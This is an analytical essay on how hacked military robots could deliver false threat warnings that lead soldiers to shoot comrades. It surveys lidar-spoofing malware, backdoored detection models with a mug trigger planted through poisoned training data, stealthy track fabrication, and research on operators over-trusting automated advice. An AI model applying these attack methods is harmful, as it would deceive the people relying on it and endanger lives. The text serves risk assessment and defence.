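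Hallyburton and Pajic then tested the malware on a tactical vehicle that follows a route by itself. When false person-like objects appeared across its path, the vehicle tried to drive around them and eventually aborted its mission, although nobody had tampered with its cameras, which still showed a clear route.

This is strong evidence that false data from one sensor can change what a military vehicle does, but it doesn't show that the attack would work in the field. The researchers demonstrated each effect once, under supervision. Because the maker helped them, they did not show how an enemy would get the malware into a lidar. Outdoors, the malware occasionally switched on by accident, which could expose the attack weeks early. The vehicle also acted on the false figures itself and didn't report them to a soldier.

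A more accurate detection model might not solve the problem. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added false vehicles to recorded lidar data and found that models with better scores on standard driving tests tended to be easier to fool. They traced this to a common training method that pastes extra objects into scenes to give the model more examples.

### A detection model trained to make mistakes

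An attacker can also corrupt the software that interprets the sensor data, without tampering with the sensors. One way is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model learns from doctored training data. The model works normally until a particular object, called the trigger, comes into view. It might then report an object that isn't there, give a real one the wrong label or miss it.

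The attacker has to alter the training data, or publish a ready-made model that the robot's maker downloads and adapts. This must happen long before the patrol, and somebody has to bring the trigger into the camera's view at the right moment. The attack doesn't change the camera's picture, so a person who sees it could notice the mistake. The maker's testers probably won't discover the problem unless the trigger appears in their test pictures.

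Early backdoors often failed when the trigger's size and position changed. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label objects as people when a small printed-looking patch appeared in the picture. The backdoor worked up to 87% of the time when the patch had the same size and position as in training, but about 4% of the time on average when they used smaller patches and moved them around the picture. On a patrol, an attacker can't count on the trigger appearing in one corner of the image.

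The team therefore used an ordinary mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several angles and pasted it into training pictures at many sizes and positions. They report that this was about 37% more effective than earlier designs and did not reduce the model's accuracy on normal pictures. The mug shows that a trigger can look harmless, but a camera can detect a mug on a table much more easily than one in a hedge at dusk. *BadDet+* (2026) notes that earlier research found computer-generated triggers often fail on physical objects.

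Nobody knows how well such attacks on AI would work in combat. DARPA started a programme called SABER to find out by building a team that attacks the AI in military systems as an enemy would. In its programme description, DARPA says that researchers usually test these attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the risks to AI in the field "remain largely unknown". This uncertainty is a reason not to assume that an 83% or 92.5% success rate would hold on a patrol, but it isn't evidence that the rate would be near zero.

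### Changed tracks and labels

That uncertainty matters less if the attacker changes the detection model's output after it has finished. Someone who controls the tracking program, or can publish messages on the robot's internal network, can replace a correct result with a false one without fooling any AI. The camera's pictures and the original detections stay accurate, so an operator watching the video could notice the discrepancy, as could software that compares the track with the detections behind it.

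An attacker can usefully change two parts of a track, the label and the position. Changing one word in the label can mark a comrade as an enemy. If the attacker shifts a man's reported position by one metre every second, his symbol moves at walking pace, and after half a minute it is 30 metres from him.

Research on self-driving cars suggests that small changes like these can escape notice. Some experimental cars share what their sensors detect, so that each can learn about objects it can't see. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) examines an attack in which one participant secretly shifts the positions of real objects in the shared data. The attack adapted to the traffic as it went and kept each change too small to trigger the defences. It caused detection errors in over 90% of attempts, but led to unsafe driving, such as needless hard braking,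 in at most half of the scenarios.

An attacker can also shift a track by making the robot misjudge its own position. In an outdoor test for *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser points shifted a ground vehicle's position estimate by roughly 3 to 5 metres. The attack was weaker than in simulation because the laser could reach only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 scanning layers. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), used moving false points and raised the average success rate from 22.8% to 87.2% across three positioning programs, but its real-world test was indoors. This kind of error moves everything the robot reports in the same direction, so it is a poor way to mislead a soldier about one particular man.

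### False messages and displays

Finally, an attacker who controls the radio network or the tablet can invent a warning that the robot never sent. The Pentagon testers who put a joke message on a weapon system's screens had this kind of control. The robot's pictures, detections and tracks would all be correct, and its log would contain no such warning. An operator could discover the deception by comparing the log with the tablet. If the attacker had changed only one tablet, a second soldier could also discover it by checking another.

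A false warning can look exactly like a real one to a trained crew, even on a display that is working properly and has not been hacked. On 1 March 2025, several flights near Reagan National Airport in Washington received urgent cockpit alerts to take evasive action. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blamed anti-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy, which he said had used a frequency similar to that of the planes' warning system. Flying reported that the Secret Service denied testing any such system in the area that day. Nobody has suggested that the alerts were an attack.

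### Four kinds of false information

Suppose a soldier has walked around the far end of a hedge at dusk to check a gate. His comrade gets a warning from the robot, raises his rifle and looks. How well the comrade can check the warning by sight depends on what the attacker has falsified.

| False information | What is at the marked spot | How far the soldier's eyes contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented enemy | Nobody | Most, if the ground is open |
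| A real enemy moved to a false position | Nobody, or the man at the gate | A lot if the spot is empty, little if the man is there |
| A friend relabelled as hostile | The man at the gate | Little, unless the soldier recognises him |
| A missing friendly marker | The man at the gate, with no symbol | Least, because the tablet makes no claim to check |

A false report of an enemy is easiest to disprove on open ground in daylight. It is harder to disprove if the enemy is supposedly behind a hedge, because the hedge looks the same whether or not a well-hidden gunman is there. The soldier may fire into the hedge, but he will hit someone on his own side only if they are near the line of fire.

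A warning that misplaces a real enemy may be more persuasive than one that invents an enemy, since other evidence supports part of it. The soldiers may have heard a shot or seen movement, so they already know that someone is out there. If the hacker moves the symbol marking the enemy to a gate where another man is standing, a soldier who looks there may mistake him for the enemy.

Relabelling a friend as an enemy gives the soldier even less reason for doubt. The warning is right about the man's position, movement and rifle, and wrong only about his side. To notice the error, the soldier has to recognise the man's uniform, face or walk, which may be impossible through a thermal sight at 200 metres.

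A missing friendly marker removes the soldier's cue to hold his fire, but it isn't a threat warning and on its own gives him no reason to shoot. Soldiers who know that a marker can vanish when a battery dies may not read much into its absence. The danger is greater if the robot's software treats an armed person as hostile when it has no record of a friend nearby, because deleting that record can then also produce a red symbol.

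Most published experiments involve invented objects, because a car that brakes for nothing is an obvious danger on the road. Invented objects may be the least effective kind of false information to use against a patrol. No one appears to have publicly tested what a soldier does when friendly markers are deleted from the display. An attacker who already controls the tracks or the display could try deleting them without special equipment, so the lack of experiments is little evidence of how difficult it would be.

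### Whether the attacker knows where the soldiers are

A convincing false warning seems to require information that an enemy rarely has. To relabel the man at the gate at the right moment, the attacker must know that the man is there, that he is on the platoon's side and that his comrade can't see him clearly. Soldiers move constantly, so a warning that was plausible a minute ago may now point at someone everybody can see. This is a serious obstacle for an enemy who uses a laser or a printed sign, because he has only his own view of the field.

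It is weaker against an enemy who has hacked the robot, because that enemy may be able to get the missing information from the robot itself. Several of the Vision 60's flaws would let an attacker watch its live video. Software meant to avoid labelling friends as hostile also needs a record of where the friends are, and an attacker who can read that record knows where to aim a false warning. The platoon could keep such records off the robot, but then the robot would make more accidental errors about who is a friend.

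The attacker might not have to watch the scene. The malware that Hallyburton and Pajic planted reads the lidar's live data, so the person who triggered it didn't need to know the tactical vehicle's route or see its sensor data. The false figures the malware added to the vehicle's view fitted the surroundings, including the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves behind it.

The experiment resolves only part of the objection. The malware fitted a human shape into a scene, but it didn't work out which real people were friends or what a particular soldier could see from where he stood. The robot's camera may also show the man at the gate without showing that his comrade can see him clearly from the other side. An attacker with a live link could wait for a better moment, but would have to keep the link open without anyone noticing. Malware working alone would have to choose the moment itself,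 and no published experiment has shown malware doing that.

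## Why soldiers might believe the warning

A false warning is useless to the enemy if the soldier ignores it. But believing a robot can be reasonable, because if its warnings are usually right, a soldier who dismissed them would eventually miss a real enemy. This section first covers how much a warning should change a soldier's mind, then how people actually behave.

### How much a warning is worth

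Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that one in five of the people a robot detects is hostile, and that the robot sends a warning for 95% of hostile people and 5% of harmless ones, including the platoon's own soldiers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Among 1,000 people, 200 are hostile and produce 190 warnings, while 800 are harmless and produce 40. So 190 of the 230 warnings are correct:

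P(hostile | warning) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%

One red symbol should therefore raise the soldier's estimate of the chance that a person is hostile from 20% to 83%. In a quiet area where only 2% of people are hostile, a warning from the same robot should raise the estimate to only 28%, because most of its warnings would be about harmless people, who far outnumber hostile ones.

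If there is also a 10% chance that an attacker controls the robot and makes it warn about every harmless person, while leaving warnings about real enemies unchanged, the chance of a warning for a harmless person rises from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. By the same calculation as before, the probability that a person is hostile given a warning is then 0.19 / 0.306, or 62%. The soldier should still think the person is probably hostile, but nearly four in ten warnings are now about harmless people.

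If an attacker certainly controls the robot and makes it send a warning about everyone, a warning carries no information, and the soldier should go back to the 20% estimate. An attacker could also suppress warnings about enemies and send them only about friends, in which case a red symbol would be evidence that the person is a friend. The symbol on the tablet looks the same in every case. To interpret it, the soldier needs to estimate the chance that someone has hacked the robot, and the display can't provide that estimate.

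A real attacker would probably send fewer false warnings than this, because a robot that suddenly warns about every farmer and comrade would reveal that it had been hacked. If the attacker falsifies only one warning in a month, the average warning is still about 83% likely to be correct. Soldiers are right to take most of the warnings seriously, which makes the false one easier to believe.

### People who let a robot overrule them

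Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. In their first experiment, 135 undergraduates recruited at a Californian university each sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each destination, the participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a mark on each picture that meant either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

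The robot couldn't interpret the pictures. Its program made it agree with the participant half the time and disagree half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than guessing. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time and felt more confident about it.

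Participants had reasons to be careful. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and the robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes and had told them the final decision was theirs.

A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced a larger effect. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of cases and their decision about killing in 66.7%. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than guessing. Participants deferred to the humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box in 65.1%. A symbol on a soldier's tablet is more like the text box, so a military robot probably doesn't need a face or a voice to be persuasive.

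The 60% figure can't be taken as the rate at which a false warning would persuade a soldier, because the participants were civilians and the task tested their memory of a symbol, not their ability to recognise a person. Holbrook and colleagues also made the task hard enough to leave people unsure. Those who gave way to the robot in the first experiment had put their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Nobody told the participants which of their answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. A soldier gets at least some feedback, because a suspected enemy sometimes turns out to be a civilian.

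Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy", as a false warning would require, than to change "enemy" to "ally". The overall reversal rates combine both kinds of change, so they probably overstate how easily a robot could persuade someone to shoot. But participants decided for themselves before the robot answered, whereas on patrol a soldier has often heard the warning "hostile" before looking at the man by the gate.

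### Whether military training helps

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university, drawn from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

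The cadets were harder to mislead than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Even the public's rate looks far lower than the one Holbrook and colleagues found, but the two studies count differently. In the aircraft test, some of the wrong advice matched a wrong answer the person had already given, so there was nothing to reverse. To correct roughly for this, suppose that half the advice was wrong and that people's first answers were right as often as in their practice rounds (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public). On those assumptions, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the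 cadets' correct answers and about a third of the public's.

A third is still well below the 58.3% and 67.3% in the drone experiments, most likely because the tasks differed. In the easier rounds, people could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture to go on. Whether people can check the advice may matter at least as much as who they are.

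The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. By its count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers nearly all of them (516).

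Cadets also changed their answers more often when the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. Trusting well-tested equipment more is sensible when it has not been hacked, but this helps an attacker who gets into a robot after it has passed its tests, because the robot keeps its good reputation.

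The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at identifying the aircraft to begin with. They sat at a screen, as did the people in both drone experiments.

### Soldiers who can't see their target

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested soldiers in conditions closer to an infantry firefight. At a US Army range in Maryland, 12 military police officers fired live ammunition at targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. The ten enemy targets in each run differed from the five friendly ones only in camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with the 2% goggles approximating dusk.

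In some runs the rifle carried a simulated identification aid. The soldier pressed a switch and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The Army was developing a real device of this kind, which sent a signal to a transponder on a comrade's helmet. Such a device would report "unknown" both for an enemy and for a comrade whose battery had died.

When the aid worked perfectly, the soldiers shot no friends in 180 chances. Kogler also tested an aid that recognised only three of the five friends in each run. No soldier with this aid shot more than two friends in a run, which suggests that the only friends they shot at were those it missed. On that assumption, Kogler's counts give the following rates.

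| Light through the goggles | Friends shot with no aid | Friends shot after the aid gave "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

With so few soldiers, the differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance. When the aid failed to recognise a friend, soldiers seem to have been about as dangerous to that friend as they were without the aid, and they were very dangerous when wearing the darkest goggles. Overall, the faulty aid still saved friends, because soldiers spared the ones it did recognise.

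The soldiers who fired at an "unknown" were taking the odds into account. Kogler had told them how reliable the aid was and had ordered them to shoot enemies on sight. With the faulty aid, each run had ten enemies and two unrecognised friends, so an "unknown" was an enemy 10 times in 12, or 83% of the time. Soldiers who rely on an aid exactly as much as its accuracy justifies will still shoot some friends if they can't see well and have three seconds to decide.

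The aid's failure to recognise a friend in this experiment is much like the missing friendly marker that an attacker might cause by deleting a record. However, the failures followed a preset schedule, and the aid never labelled anyone "hostile", which might be more persuasive than "unknown".

People can also rely too much on an aid that is often wrong. Kogler describes a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which students searched pictures of terrain for camouflaged soldiers with a computer's help. The students relied on the computer too much even when its reliability was only 60%. Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is might help, since the West Point cadets gave less weight to advice from a source that was still in testing. But if an enemy has secretly hacked a robot, nobody can give soldiers the right figure, because the maker tested the robot before it was hacked.

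*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested a display closer to the one in the patrol scenario. In virtual reality, active-duty US soldiers watched a figure in camouflage walk towards them along a street and decided whether it was friend or enemy. In some blocks of trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure showed an AI's changing estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The team analysed data from 29 of the 36 soldiers.

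Without the AI's estimate, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. When the camouflage pattern was clear, they answered "enemy" only about a third of the time, and their "enemy" answers were right more often than their "friend" answers. For figures that started 75 metres away, about 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of "friend" answers. With the row of dots, 33% of "enemy" answers were wrong, and most of that difference disappeared. For figures that started at 50 metres, the soldiers stayed cautious with or without the AI.

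The samples are small and the ranges of uncertainty around 18% and 33% overlap, so the size of the change is doubtful. For the patrol scenario, the pattern matters more than the size, because it makes Holbrook's finding that people hesitate to reclassify an ally as an enemy less reassuring. Gardony and colleagues attribute the soldiers' caution to their training against friendly fire. A threat display seems able to reduce that caution for distant targets, where soldiers have the most trouble telling friend from enemy.

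### How a good record makes a robot more persuasive

Some soldiers distrust armed robots from the start. In 2020 the US Army had 12 soldiers test armed robotic vehicles with live ammunition at Fort Carson, Colorado. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) asked the crews to rate the vehicles from 1 to 7. Drivers gave an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness, and gunners gave 3.50. The crews did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automated systems.

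An enemy who hacked those vehicles might have struggled to fool anyone. The crews had good reasons for their low ratings, since the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and had to drive slowly when they steered themselves. Brewer and colleagues expect trust to grow as the machines improve. An army is unlikely to send a robot on patrol until soldiers find it useful, so much of this distrust may have gone by the time the patrol scenario becomes possible.

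Soldiers can then come to trust the robot too much. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort, and after 50 correct warnings, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. If the robot makes an obvious mistake every few days, its soldiers stay in the habit of checking.

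A long record of accuracy is good evidence against random faults, but not against an attacker who is waiting to send a false warning. A robot that got one warning in five wrong at random would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance (0.8 to the power of 50) of getting 50 right in a row, so after such a run a soldier can safely rule that fault out. But the robot would be just as accurate while an attacker waited, so a soldier who thought there was a 10% chance of a waiting attacker before the run should still think so after it. In practice, hardly anyone would still be as wary by then.

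This gives an enemy a reason to wait before sending a false warning. But while the enemy waits, the hacked robot keeps helping the platoon, and each day adds to the risk that a software update or an inspection will remove the enemy's access.

### What happens once soldiers know about a hack

After the platoon learns that an enemy has hacked one robot, the danger is that soldiers will ignore real warnings. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their own robot is compromised as in the Bayes example. A warning then means only a 31% chance of an enemy. Many soldiers would ignore it, and they would usually be right. But the robot would still flag 190 of every 200 real enemies, and the platoon would lose the benefit of those warnings.

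The news would spread to other units with the same model, whose robots might be working properly. Soldiers can distrust a system they have never used. At Fort Carson, the gunners had never used the vehicles' self-driving but rated it poorly, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. An enemy might therefore gain from a hack even if the army discovers it before anyone dies, provided that enough soldiers stop listening to their robots.

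People have also died because a crew rejected correct information. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment. Crews have also accepted incorrect information, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

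Trust in a robot can recover if people understand what went wrong. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them straight away. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave one. The result may not carry over to soldiers, because declining a request in a game is much less serious than reporting a comrade as an enemy. An attacker who controls a hacked robot's messages can also supply a reassuring explanation, so soldiers would need to hear what went wrong from someone other than the robot.

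### Experiments with robots under attack

In almost all of these experiments, the aid was wrong by chance or by design of the test, and the scenario had no enemy. The closest study to the patrol scenario is *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), which had 32 air force officers control a simulated ground robot for eight missions, some of which included cyber-attacks. An automated monitor, called the sentinel, sometimes alerted the officers to an attack, sometimes missed one and sometimes raised a false alarm.

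When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers often noticed that something was wrong. They grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Even so, Gay and colleagues classed 21.9% of the officers' responses to missed attacks as over-reliance on the system and another 17.2% as less desirable for other reasons. They classed 95.3% of responses to false alarms as highly desirable.

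This is the best evidence that military people can sense an attack without an alert, and that many of them go along with the compromised machine anyway. Greater suspicion was associated with slower and worse decisions overall. Suspicion may not have caused them, because a confusing attack can both arouse suspicion and make the right response harder to find. Still, the result suggests that just urging soldiers to be suspicious could slow them down without improving their choices, and that better displays and training would have to give them a useful way to act on their doubts. Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems.

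The officers were sitting at a desk, deciding how to handle their own robot. None of them had to decide in three seconds whether to shoot a man the robot had labelled hostile. Gay, who used the same approach in an earlier dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, wrote that there was little research on how operators detect and respond to such attacks.

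In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, crews flew a simulated drone with a teammate they were meant to think was a computer. In the last mission, an attacker hijacked this artificial pilot, which then gave the crew false and harmful information about the drone's destination. This closely resembles the deception in the patrol scenario, but the attack happened only once, and the study's analysis excluded it to focus on ordinary failures.

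The Marine Corps hosted a human-machine teaming experiment at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, in which infantry Marines worked with a small ground robot that cleared rooms in a mock town, apparently without any deception. No published experiment seems to have combined soldiers, a live robot and deliberate false warnings, so nobody has measured how often soldiers on patrol would believe such a warning. The experiments with advice make it likely that some would, particularly in poor light, but none of their percentages can be used as the rate on a patrol.

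ARC's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a project that began in 2025 with US Army involvement, may close part of the gap. Its researchers plan to stage physical and digital attacks on a ground vehicle's perception in simulation and study how well its human operators respond. The subjects will be operators supervising a vehicle rather than riflemen walking beside one.

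## How a false warning becomes a friendly-fire death

A soldier who believes a false warning will kill a comrade only if the comrade is where the warning points and the soldier mistakes him for the enemy. The rules of engagement, which are the orders on when soldiers may fire, also have to allow the shot. Even then, the comrade dies only if nobody stops the soldier from firing and the wound is fatal.

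### The odds for one false warning

Engineers use an event tree to trace an accident from its first event to its possible outcomes. At each branch, something either stops the accident or lets it continue. The probability of each outcome is found by multiplying the probabilities along its path, as with the four premises. All the values in this tree are invented.

| Step | Warning at a random moment | Attacker waits for a friend to be there |
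|---|---|---|
| A friend is in the sector the warning points to | 0.3 | 1 |
| The soldier accepts the warning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No check stops the shot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The shot is fatal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Death per false warning** | **2.7%** | **9%** |

The "no check" row combines three probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the soldier fails to recognise his comrade, a 90% chance that the rules let him fire and a 70% chance that nobody intervenes in time, they multiply to about 0.5. Kogler's live-fire tests suggest that the figure could be higher in poor light.

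An attacker who sends false warnings at random moments would need about 37 for each death, but only about 11 if they wait until a friendly soldier is in the sector. If the soldiers' positions change every ten minutes and a friendly soldier is in the sector 30% of the time, the wait would average about half an hour.

This limits the earlier rule that halving any one chance halves the risk. Suppose the platoon spreads out so that a friend is in the sector only 15% of the time. The risk from a randomly timed warning falls to 1.35%, but an attacker who can see where the soldiers are can wait about twice as long for a friend to enter the sector, which keeps the risk at 9%. A better check before firing would reduce both risks.

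Averages from testing can mislead an army in the same way. If 1,000 false warnings from random faults in an exercise would have caused 27 deaths, the army could truthfully report a death rate of 2.7%. But all 27 deaths might come from the 300 warnings that pointed at a friend, and 12 of them from the 60 of those warnings that came at dusk. An enemy who sent false warnings only at dusk, and only about friends, could then expect a death rate of 20%.

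The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) found that friendly fire has historically been most likely early in a conflict, in poor visibility and along the boundaries between units. An enemy can easily predict some of these conditions, because it knows when it gets dark and may know where two units meet. But the 9% applies only to an attacker who can also see where individual soldiers are, for example through the robot's camera.

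### The Patriot crew and the Tornado

Real cases show how the checks in the tree can fail together. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a missile from a US Army Patriot battery destroyed it, killing both men aboard. No hacking was involved. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the British inquiry, explains what went wrong.

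The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. Patriot's computer chose that symbol from the object's flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base also met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

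The aircraft should still have identified itself. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches. The crew had procedures for flying with a broken IFF but no reason to use them.

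All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado might have disabled that mode too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic and could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Another unit might have recognised the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

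The rules of engagement did not stop the shot either, because they allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators reached a similar conclusion and found no negligence by the crew.

A rule that lets soldiers defend themselves depends on what they believe is happening, and a robot's warning helps shape that belief. If the robot reports a rifleman aiming at the platoon, a soldier who believes it may also believe that the rules let him shoot at once. A stricter rule, such as one that requires him to see a weapon first, would do little to protect a comrade on patrol, because the comrade would be carrying a rifle.

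The Patriot computer also treated a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Robot software could make the same mistake about a soldier if an attacker deleted the soldier's friendly marker.

The crew's trust in the machine had a purpose. MIT Technology Review quotes a US defence task force that criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" operation but also wrote that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. If the anti-radiation missile had been real, the crew's quick response would have been correct. Soldiers on patrol face a similar trade-off with only seconds to decide, and each second they spend checking a warning puts them in more danger if the enemy is real.

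### Cases in which somebody had the right information

In 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The Patriot crew had little access to better information, but these pilots were in radio contact with people who had it. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditor, reports that the crew of the American radar plane controlling the flights knew that the Black Hawks were in the area. The fighter pilots did not know. They twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically, and nobody told them about the Black Hawks.

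Each pilot then flew past once to look. They were too fast, too high and too far away to have much chance of seeing the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman wasn't sure but didn't tell him so. The pilots also didn't report the unknown aircraft to the officer aboard the radar plane who had the authority to stop the attack, though standing orders required it.

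The Air Force's investigators had blamed the missing electronic reply on a wrong code in the Black Hawks, but GAO found that this explanation was mistaken. Officials in charge of the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry, so time pressure, which explains much of the Tornado case, explains less of this one. A second look might have saved the helicopters, but only if the pilots had flown close enough to see something that could change their minds. Similarly, a second glance at a dark figure behind a hedge helps a soldier only if it shows enough to change the soldier's mind.

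The best-documented recent case involved both wrong data and a failure to intervene. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American Super Hornet jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. They had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni force attacking the ships. One of the cruiser's missiles hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

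The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. They also believed that IFF and Link 16, the data network that shares positions among ships and aircraft, were working, but both had been failing for weeks. Watchstanders did not know that IFF was down that night because nobody had properly reported the faults, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A senior officer said the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, which made it a common-cause failure. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on fixes to the ships' combat system.

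Other sources of information were weak at the same moment. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble. But some correct data got through. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

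A faster order could not have saved the jet that was hit, because the missile was already in the air. It might have spared the next jet, since the launches were about a minute apart. On patrol, anyone intervening has to do so before the shot, because a rifle bullet leaves no time afterward.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire "was wrong when measured against the totality of information" he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who should have challenged the decision didn't do so firmly enough. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group. A platoon that has just received its robots would also have had little practice working with them.

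An enemy may have helped cause a friendly-fire incident in March 2026. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet. In June, three men who said they had flown into Kuwait that day told Iranian state television that their intrusion had set off the mistake, according to Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026). Although they had every reason to boast and no official finding supports them, their story is plausible, and it involves no hacking.

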